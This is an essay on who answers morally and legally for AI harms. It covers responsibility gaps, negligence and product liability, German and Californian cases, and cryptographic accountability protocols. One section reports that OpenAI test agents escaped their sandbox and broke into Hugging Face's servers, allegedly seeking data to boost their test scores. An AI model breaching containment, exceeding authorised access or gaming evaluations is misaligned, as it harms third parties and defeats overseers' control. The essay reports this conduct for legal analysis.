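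Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck, despite having taken every precaution. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, because he caused the death and all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents. Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. This driver does not endorse any reason for hitting the child, and has no cause to make his decisions differently in future.

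Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver did everything he should have done, but his precautions failed, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for him.

The driver should not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the parents and harm them further. He can avoid this by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. The explanation may be very short. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from the driver that he was careful, even if they already know it. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he admits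 that his argument does not settle the matter.

(Strict answerability resembles strict liability in law in that neither requires fault. But the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, whereas this makes no difference under strict liability.)

The driver seems to owe the parents something more specific than kindness. They could reasonably ask him to justify driving down that road at that speed, and he would wrong them by walking away. They could not reasonably ask this of a passer-by, who would be callous to shrug at the accident but whom nobody would call answerable for it. It is less clear that what the driver owes amounts to moral responsibility, and Kiener acknowledges that some philosophers will deny it.

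### Too many people to ask

When Kiener applies this view to AI, he finds that too many people are answerable. He describes a crash involving Carol, who designed a car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds the car up because it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Adding more contributors would not reduce the responsibility of either, he argues, because responsibility is not divided among the people who share it.

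Kiener excludes anyone whose fault did not contribute to the harm, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that the car did not use.

Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks, and that many have further duties because of their jobs. For example, testers have to try unusual situations, interface designers have to make warnings clear, and executives have to give safety enough weight. In the faultless version of the benefits case, the claimant could demand answers from the firm's engineers and testers, the managers who bought the model, the inspectors and the official. Kiener's assumption seems right for all of them, but less obviously so for a worker who labels data without knowing what the labels are for.

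When so many people are responsible, holding all of them answerable is not feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that volunteering can help. Someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to single them out, and this permission removes the injustice. Because the volunteer was already answerable, this also strengthens his earlier view against the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing.

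The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds. Starting with the people who contributed most isn't arbitrary, and Kiener himself says they may have a stronger duty to answer. However, philosophers disagree about how to measure contributions. If causing a crash means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each bear less responsibility when the crash needs both their contributions than when either would have been enough. They each bear more if causing it means making a difference to whether it happens.

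It may be easier to put the questions to an organisation, which is one of Bovens's solutions to the problem of many hands. The claimant could ask the agency, which would have to collect answers from its staff and the firm. This would not help with the AI tool from the garage, because its makers have no organisation to speak for them.

### Victims who want someone to blame

An explanation may not satisfy a victim who wants to see someone punished. In 2016 John Danaher called this the retribution gap. Gogoshin (2024) explains in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that Danaher thinks the public relies on the law to manage the urge for retribution. If a machine causes a death and nobody deserves punishment, the law may be unable to manage that urge, and people may lose trust in the law.

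Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where someone should be responsible but nobody is. The movements of the planets leave no such gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be responsible for them. He argues that a fair system for demanding answers would remove the need for blame, unless the answers revealed that someone was at fault.

An explanation may not satisfy the victim. The people who give it have an interest in saying that they took every care, so she has little reason to believe them unless a tribunal can check the evidence. Even if the tribunal confirms that nobody was at fault, she may still be angry. But satisfying that anger would mean punishing an innocent person, perhaps the official who happened to be closest to the harm, so an explanation and compensation may be all she can fairly demand.

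Other critics question the desire for retribution itself. Steven Kraaijeveld argues that the intuitions behind it are unreliable. Gogoshin doubts that this answers Danaher, who is concerned with what happens to the law when people have these intuitions. Gogoshin prefers Königs's reply that the law can satisfy the public's desire for justice with forward-looking measures, such as a tribunal suspending the benefits model. Gogoshin also argues that blame does a lot of harm and that people should not try to save the practice from AI. None of this establishes how the public would react if the courts punished nobody for a death.

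Königs thinks responsibility gaps need not be a problem even if they exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity nobody minds. Yet Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), welcomes some gaps, because machines can relieve people of the burden of certain tragic choices. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and lets a system decide which of two patients gets it. The doctors may be glad they don't have to feel guilty about the choice. The family of the patient who died could accept that and still want an explanation.

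### Do more autonomous agents widen the gap?

Since 2025 the debate has turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people with little supervision. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap" that arises because an agent represents its user but acts partly on its own, leaving the user with less knowledge and control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous agent may have no human operator at all, and warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

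Harm is even harder to foresee or control when agents interact. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several influences on what an agent does, including the developer's or deployer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, and other agents. It concludes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. That does not establish a responsibility gap, because premise 1 requires only *enough* control, and an employer can be responsible for an employee's actions without having complete control over them.

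*Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when one agent triggers another, it may be unclear whether the owner, the user who started the process or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for the result. Current agents also lack reliable ways to establish their own identity and that of whoever they are dealing with, and this accountability gap will widen as autonomy increases unless developers build these in. This is a more practical problem than the gap Matthias described, because someone may well have been at fault and the victim just can't find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective for related reasons, and would replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

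*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that an AI system that cannot respond to norms cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people. Designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its work. This explains why nobody can pass responsibility to the machine, but it does not show that some person must always be responsible, since earthquakes cannot respond to norms either and nobody is responsible for them.

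Greater autonomy therefore makes it harder to find out who should answer for a harm, but it does not necessarily create more harms that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the agency replaces its model with an agent that exchanges messages with the agents of banks and landlords, and a false report from one of them stops the claimant's payments. The agency could hardly have predicted that particular message, but researchers have now published warnings that agents trigger one another's behaviour and cannot reliably verify identities. An agency that lets its agent stop payments based on such messages is taking a risk it should know about.

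## What must be shown before a court holds an AI company liable?

A person who sues an AI company must show that the facts fit a recognised legal claim. In most civil cases she must also show that her version of the facts is more likely true than not. Claims over harm usually concern negligence, a defective product or the acts of an agent. Each type of claim requires some of the four conditions of moral blame (causation, fault, knowledge and control) but not others.

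### Negligence, defective products and agents

Negligence is the closest of the three to ordinary blame. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Judges compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the court held that this was no defence. A benefits agency that never asked about its model's errors could be negligent for the same reason, even though Beckers's definition would excuse it.

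American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 to decide what care is reasonable. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden (B) was smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the agency could write to every flagged claimant before stopping any payments. Each letter would cost $10, and the letters would clear 80% of the honest claimants, who would otherwise lose $500 each. About 85% of the flagged claimants are honest, so each letter would prevent an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.8 × $500, or $340. Waiting for replies would also mean paying the 900 fraudsters for longer. If that cost $500 per fraudster, it would add about $77 to the cost of each of the 5,850 letters. The burden would then be about $87 per letter, which is less than the $340 expected loss,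 so an agency that didn't write would be negligent.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, but only in its general kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. A developer could likewise be negligent even if it could not have predicted its model's exact mistake, but lawyers will argue about how broadly to describe the kind of harm. 정 (2026), in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, a Korean summary of *New York Times* reporting, says legal experts expect foreseeability to be a main issue in AI cases. They think negligence may be hard to prove when an AI does something its developer did not expect.

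Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. If one glass bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hidden crack and explodes, the manufacturer pays, however good its inspections were.

Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same, so a claim about an AI model will usually concern its design or the warnings that came with it. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to asking whether the designer was at fault. Courts have also disagreed for decades about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide pursue product liability claims over a chatbot app made by Character Technologies.

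The third kind of liability covers wrongs that someone else commits on the defendant's behalf. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. This rule generally doesn't apply to independent contractors, because the person who hires them doesn't direct how they work. A company is also bound by contracts that its agents make with actual or apparent authority.

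These rules need some adjustment to apply to AI, because they require the employee to have done something wrong, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can do wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent.

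| Condition of blame | Negligence | Strict product liability | Liability for an agent's acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Kept | Kept: the defect must cause the harm | Kept: the agent's act must cause the harm |
| Fault | Kept, but judged against a reasonable person | Dropped, although a test for defective design can resemble it | Dropped for the employer, usually kept for the employee |
| Knowledge | Reduced to what the defendant should have foreseen | Mostly dropped | Dropped for the employer |
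| Control | Kept, as the availability of a reasonable precaution | Mostly dropped | Kept, as the right to direct the agent's work |

These may not help the claimant in the benefits case much. Her loss is purely financial. Negligence law in many countries compensates such losses only in limited circumstances, and product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. An appeal to the tribunal could help her more than a lawsuit.

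### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German case shows that a company can lose in court over its AI's output without anyone proving negligence or a defect. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making several false claims about two publishing companies. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and shows with its search results.

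In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for one publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. Google's AI had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses. One of its main sources was a law firm's article that did not mention either publisher. The publishers complained on 2 February, first by letter and then through Google's online form, but a search eight days later produced much the same text.

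German law separates people who directly interfere with someone's rights from those who contribute indirectly. An ordinary search engine contributes indirectly because it only helps people find what others have written, so it has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also protected its AI summary. The judges disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They attributed these claims to Google "because it alone has influence over the AI's offering and the algorithms", as translated in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

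Google's other defences also failed:

- **Users can check the links.** The judges compared the summary to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without reading the article. It carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every source anyway.
- **Search engines need protection.** Links already make the internet usable without AI summaries. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence for this.
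- **Customers had made similar complaints online.** Reviews by unknown users did not show that the accusations were true, and Google had the burden of showing this for the most damaging ones.
- **The text had already changed.** Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again, and it had not given a binding promise with a penalty attached.

The judges also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made these accusations, so the publishers could not have sued them instead.

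The publishers asked for an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. A claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence. The judges also raised the possibility that Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That goes further than the ruling, which leaves open whether Google would be liable for a false summary that nobody had reported.

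The ruling was not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Another case may settle the question first. Vetrugno reports that in May 2026 a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

### Is an AI the agent of whoever deploys it?

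In *AI and Liability*, an essay written with Nathan Sanders, Schneier (2026) welcomes the Munich ruling and proposes more generally that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and a company whose employee signed a contract would have to honour it. If using an AI instead removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even when it did the work badly.

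The essay's main precedent is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount that the airline later refused to give him. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

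The case supports part of the proposal. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. So a company can't disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, but the decision does not establish that a company is liable even if it took reasonable care.

Treating the deployer as an employer would let the claimant in the benefits case sue the agency without finding out which engineer made which choice. The agency could then try to recover the money from the firm under their contract. This works less well when the deployer is a small business that bought a model from a large company. The business can't inspect the model or change how it works, and may have had to accept a contract that protects the developer. A rule that made only deployers liable would leave the developer out of the case, even though it has the most technical control.

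### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars AI developers and deployers from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026 to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

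Under the section, the plaintiff still has to prove every part of a legal claim, and the defendant keeps its other defences. The defendant can present evidence that something else caused the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the benefits case, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the model had learned a false pattern on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the pattern, or that the official should have checked the claim.

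The arguments "the AI did this by itself" and "nobody could have predicted what the AI would do" are hard to keep apart because they may depend on the same evidence. A court will have to decide when the second merely restates the first. The distinction matters most in negligence cases because, where liability does not depend on foreseeability, a defendant has fewer ways to reintroduce the AI's independence as a defense.

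### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first prominent test of the section concerns an intrusion that OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026. AI agents that it was testing left an isolated environment and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the intrusion during a cybersecurity test, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

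LASST alleges that the agents were seeking data that would improve their test scores, and that OpenAI had run the tests without its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

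California's anti-hacking law prohibits "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else to do so. It lets the computer's owner sue, but Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that break other laws. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, provided that the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

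LASST is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a serious incident to which it had responded, but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

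Knowledge may be the hardest thing for LASST to prove. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", which would require a court to attribute something like a state of mind to software and then to the company. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", deliberately avoiding finding out. This second allegation is more conventional, but it depends on what the staff knew before and during the test, so internal records would be important evidence. LASST also lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one in May, but these came to light after July, so they are better evidence that the problem could recur than that OpenAI knew about it beforehand.

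On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought a broader case against OpenAI over the same intrusion, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and that knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards made it a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

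Even if other labs have the same problem, that would not settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless. It could also count against OpenAI, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee. Both suits are still at an early stage. The Florida Attorney General, who is pursuing OpenAI separately, alleges a more serious kind of fault and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

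### New laws in Europe and proposals in the United States

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. This includes AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

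A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product, but not if it comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates under their control. Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine learns after it is released would therefore be a poor defence.

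The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

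Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Damage to property used only for professional purposes does not count. The Munich publishers and Hugging Face could not have used the directive because they are companies, and the benefits claimant could recover her missing payments only if they resulted from one of these kinds of damage.

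A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive put forward by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped with claims outside these categories. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to connect the fault to the harm. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in certain circumstances have presumed that this caused the AI's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims about AI therefore still depend on the laws of each member state, which differ.

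Proposals in Congress point in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about how their models work. More recently, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties were seeking civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

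### Should liability depend on fault?

The senators' argument about incentives is stronger for strict liability than for negligence. Suppose a company earns $600 from every million AI summaries, which do $1,000 of harm to strangers even after the company takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the company owes nothing because it took reasonable care, so it has no financial reason to offer fewer summaries. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm and loses $400 per million summaries unless it improves or withdraws them.

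Whether withdrawal would be a good result depends on what everyone else gains. If a million answers also save users $2,000 worth of time that the company can't charge for, withdrawing them would do more harm than good. This is the best version of the argument that strict liability discourages innovation. It is most persuasive for something like a cancer-screening model, whose developer would pay for the cancers it missed but capture only part of the value of those it caught. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable, but thinks it would be good if Google had to make harmful errors extremely rare. (His estimate of 16,000 wrong summaries a second is probably too high, since it applies an error rate of 10% to all Google searches, including those that display no summary.)

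Strict liability also helps victims who cannot prove what happened inside a company. The company holds most of the facts that would establish negligence, such as which tests its developers skipped. Rules on disclosure and presumptions can reduce this problem while still requiring fault, which was the idea behind the withdrawn European proposal. But they still leave a victim without compensation when everyone took proper care. It seems fairer for the company, rather than the victim, to bear that loss, because the company chose to run the risk and profited from it.

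Defenders of a fault requirement reply that it is unfair to make a company pay when it did nothing wrong. But compensation doesn't have to imply blame. A company can also insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, whereas the claimant in the benefits case has to pay her rent this month.

The fairness objection to liability without fault is much stronger when someone else misuses the AI. If a criminal uses a general-purpose model to plan a fraud, making the developer pay for all the losses would be like making a car manufacturer pay for every bank robbery in which one of its cars was the getaway car. The developer should still be liable if it was at fault for leaving out reasonable safeguards.

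The intrusion into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test rather than from misuse by an outsider. OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and designed the environment meant to contain them, while Hugging Face had no say in the risk. English judges dealt with a similar situation in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because a person who keeps something likely to cause damage if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". A similar rule for tests of dangerous AI capabilities would leave companies free to decide how to contain their agents. Victims would also not have to prove what the company's staff knew, which is the hardest part of LASST's case.

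## Can accountability be built into a system?

Someone harmed by an AI system often cannot prove what happened inside the company that built it. One response is to design systems that provide this proof. Many researchers in computer security therefore treat accountability as a technical property, which a system has if people can detect a violation of its rules and trace it to whoever caused it. Xu (2026), in *Distributed Security*, lists four requirements: detection, attribution to the right party, evidence that any outsider can check, and some form of punishment.

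The cryptocurrency network Ethereum is an example of a system with accountability built in. The participants who approve its transactions put down a deposit and sign each block of transactions they approve. If one of them signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures prove it, and the network can confiscate the deposit.

### Finding the parties who caused a violation

*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) gives a precise definition of accountability for protocols, which are fixed procedures for exchanging messages, such as the one behind an electronic election. It is impossible to catch every party that deviates from a protocol, because one party can secretly pass a password to another. The definition therefore covers only the parties whose deviation caused a violation.

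Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, use the film *Flight* to illustrate the difference between breaking a rule and causing harm. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive. He broke the rules, but a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced caused the dive. Datta and colleagues suggest that he might lose his licence, while whoever caused a fatal crash might go to prison for manslaughter.

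According to Künnemann and colleagues, a set of parties S causes a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation happened, and the parties in S deviated.
2. The same violation would still have happened if everyone outside S had followed the protocol.
3. No smaller set within S meets the first two conditions.

Suppose revealing a secret takes two keyholders, and A and B reveal one together. A's deviation alone would not have been enough, so the cause is the pair {A, B}. If A also reveals a different secret with C, there are two causes, {A, B} and {A, C}.

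The formal version uses φ for the property that the protocol should protect and t for everything that happened in one run of it. The correct verdict on t is:

apv(t) = { S : t violates φ, and S is minimal such that, for some t′, r(t, t′) holds, corrupted(t′) = S, and t′ violates φ }

Here "apv" stands for "a posteriori verdict", t is what happened, and t′ is an imagined alternative to it. The set corrupted(t′) contains the dishonest parties in t′. The relation r determines which alternatives are relevant, and at a minimum it excludes any in which a party who was honest in t becomes dishonest. If nothing violated φ, the verdict is empty.

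A protocol provides accountability for φ if it has a verdict function for which verdict(t) = apv(t) in every possible run t. This standard is demanding because the function must never miss a cause or accuse an innocent party, even though whoever applies it sees only part of what happened.

Künnemann and colleagues apply the definition to a hospital that lets doctors make exceptional requests to open the records of other doctors' patients, since they may need to in an emergency. A trusted monitor carries out only signed requests and logs them all. The property φ is that nobody makes an exceptional request. If doctors D1 and D2 each sign one, the verdict is {{D1}, {D2}}, meaning that each independently caused a violation. A third doctor, D3, who was ready to cheat but signed nothing, is not in the verdict. The monitor can compute the verdict from its log, so the system provides accountability.

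The example becomes harder if a record can also be opened by a second method, in which a doctor signs the request and the chief of medicine, C, approves it. Suppose D1 and C use this method to open a record improperly. The obvious verdict is {{D1, C}}. But D1 could have used the first method alone, and if that alternative counts, the smallest sufficient set is {D1} and the chief is not blamed. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by considering only alternatives in which the monitor takes the same steps as it actually did. Their software then proved within three seconds that the obvious verdict was correct. It had also found two attacks on their first, accidentally faulty design, and both could have led to a false accusation.

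### The verdict in the benefits case

Suppose the firm must test each version of its model on honest claims, and an official at the agency must review each flag before stopping any payments. The property φ is that no honest claimant loses payments because of a flag. The firm skips the test, the agency drops the review, and the claimant loses her payments. Both deviated, so the verdict depends on what would have happened if only one had deviated.

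In one version of the story, either lapse alone is enough to cause the harm. The claimant has just moved house, and even a tested model would flag her mismatched addresses. An official who looked at the file would then quickly clear her. But the untested model also adds a false note about a second income, which would convince any official that the flag was correct. The test would have exposed this fault.

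In another version, the harm requires both lapses. The test would have led the firm to correct the error that caused her to be flagged, and an official would have noticed the error even without the test.

| What the firm and the agency do | Either lapse is enough | Only both together are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests, agency reviews | Payments continue | Payments continue |
| Firm skips the test, agency reviews | Payments stop | Payments continue |
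| Firm tests, agency drops the review | Payments stop | Payments continue |
| Firm skips the test, agency drops the review | Payments stop | Payments stop |
| **Verdict** | {{firm}, {agency}} | {{firm, agency}} |

The first verdict is that there were two independent causes, and the second is that there was one joint cause. Like the members of the firing squad, the firm and the agency can't excuse themselves by saying the harm would have happened anyway. Neither verdict determines how much of the compensation each should pay.

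If the firm's lapse had been enough on its own to cause the loss, and the agency's had not, the verdict would be {{firm}}. It would leave out the agency, even though the agency had stopped reviewing flags altogether. That verdict would be correct about the cause of this claimant's loss, but a tribunal might still want to criticise the agency for exposing thousands of other people to the same risk, much as an airline would want to know about the pilot in *Flight*.

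### Kroll's accountable algorithms

In his 2015 doctoral dissertation, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll designed a protocol for holding public authorities to account. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) present the general approach to lawyers in *Accountable Algorithms*. They want authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning they decided every case under the same rules and fixed those rules before knowing whose cases they would decide. A tax authority, for example, can't publish its exact rule for choosing whom to audit, because tax cheats would adapt to it. But without some proof, a person facing an audit may suspect that an official picked them on a whim.

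The protocol uses two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the authority publishes it now, cannot change what is inside, and can open it later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The protocol has four steps:

1. The authority publishes a commitment to its secret policy y, such as the income above which it examines a tax return more closely.
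2. A person sends the authority their information x.
3. The authority computes the result z = f(x, y) and sends it to the person.
4. The authority adds commitments to x, y and z to a permanent public log, with a zero-knowledge proof that z follows from x and y.

The public can then check that the authority followed the policy it had committed to, without seeing the policy or anyone's tax return. The benefits agency could use this method to prove that it had applied the same fraud rule to every claimant. The method could not prove that the rule was good, which Kroll and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

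Kroll's analysis of the protocol was informal and considered only whether people could hold the authority accountable. Künnemann, Backes and Deepak Garg later found that anyone could falsely accuse the authority of cheating, because it had no way to prove what information that person had originally sent. People could therefore use the protocol to discredit an honest authority, which would make it useless as an accountability system.

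Künnemann and colleagues then designed two repairs. In the first, both sides sign their messages, and the person and the authority each make a commitment to x. In the second, the person chooses the commitment to x that appears in the public proof, so only one is needed. Their software proved that each version holds both sides accountable, taking about two hours for the first and half an hour for the second. They had left out the part of Kroll's protocol that deals with random choices, so these proofs do not cover lotteries.

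Even in the repaired protocol, an authority can stall the process by posting an invalid proof. If the log is unusable, whoever judges a complaint has to consult what Künnemann and colleagues call an oracle, a source that can confirm whether the result was correct. They want any newspaper or member of the public to be able to judge complaints, but it is hard to see where a newspaper would find such a source while the policy is secret.

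Kroll has since argued for keeping much broader records. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) shows why that history matters, using the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket. It destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996 because its software crashed while converting a number that was too large for the new format. A technical log could reveal the crash, but not the decisions that led to it. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected for efficiency when they wrote the code for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, and the new team reused it without checking. The faulty routine wasn't needed after liftoff. Programmers, testers and managers could all have discovered the problem, but nobody held any of them directly responsible. Kroll thinks that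 clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand more testing.

### Rules, records and counterfactuals

The formal definition works only if there is a written rule to violate. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) extends it to protocols with any number of parties and adds that φ must hold whenever everybody follows the protocol. If it doesn't, Morio and Künnemann conclude that someone has defined the protocol or the property badly. But in the faultless version of the benefits case, everyone takes proper care and an honest claimant still loses her payments. Under the definition this is a design error, so the definition can't be used to determine who should answer for the harm.

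The agency could choose a property it can guarantee, such as "no payments stop until an official has reviewed the flag". The protocol would then detect any official who skipped a review. It would find no violation if an official reviewed the flag but made an honest mistake.

*Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) acknowledges that software sometimes causes harms that no existing law prohibits because nobody foresaw them. Kroll answers that oversight does not need a rule written in advance. A court can decide after the event whether copying was fair use, even though nobody could have written a complete rule beforehand. An overseer could judge an AI system's effects in the same way, using the records as evidence. This is a good answer, but it makes accountability depend on the overseer's judgment as well as the system's design.

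The records also have to be trustworthy. Logs are ordinary computer files, and Kroll and colleagues point out that intruders often rewrite them to hide what they did. Engineers can largely solve this by making changes detectable. Certificate Transparency, for instance, keeps public logs of the digital certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Auditors can check that nobody has altered the logs, and website owners can discover certificates issued for their sites without permission.

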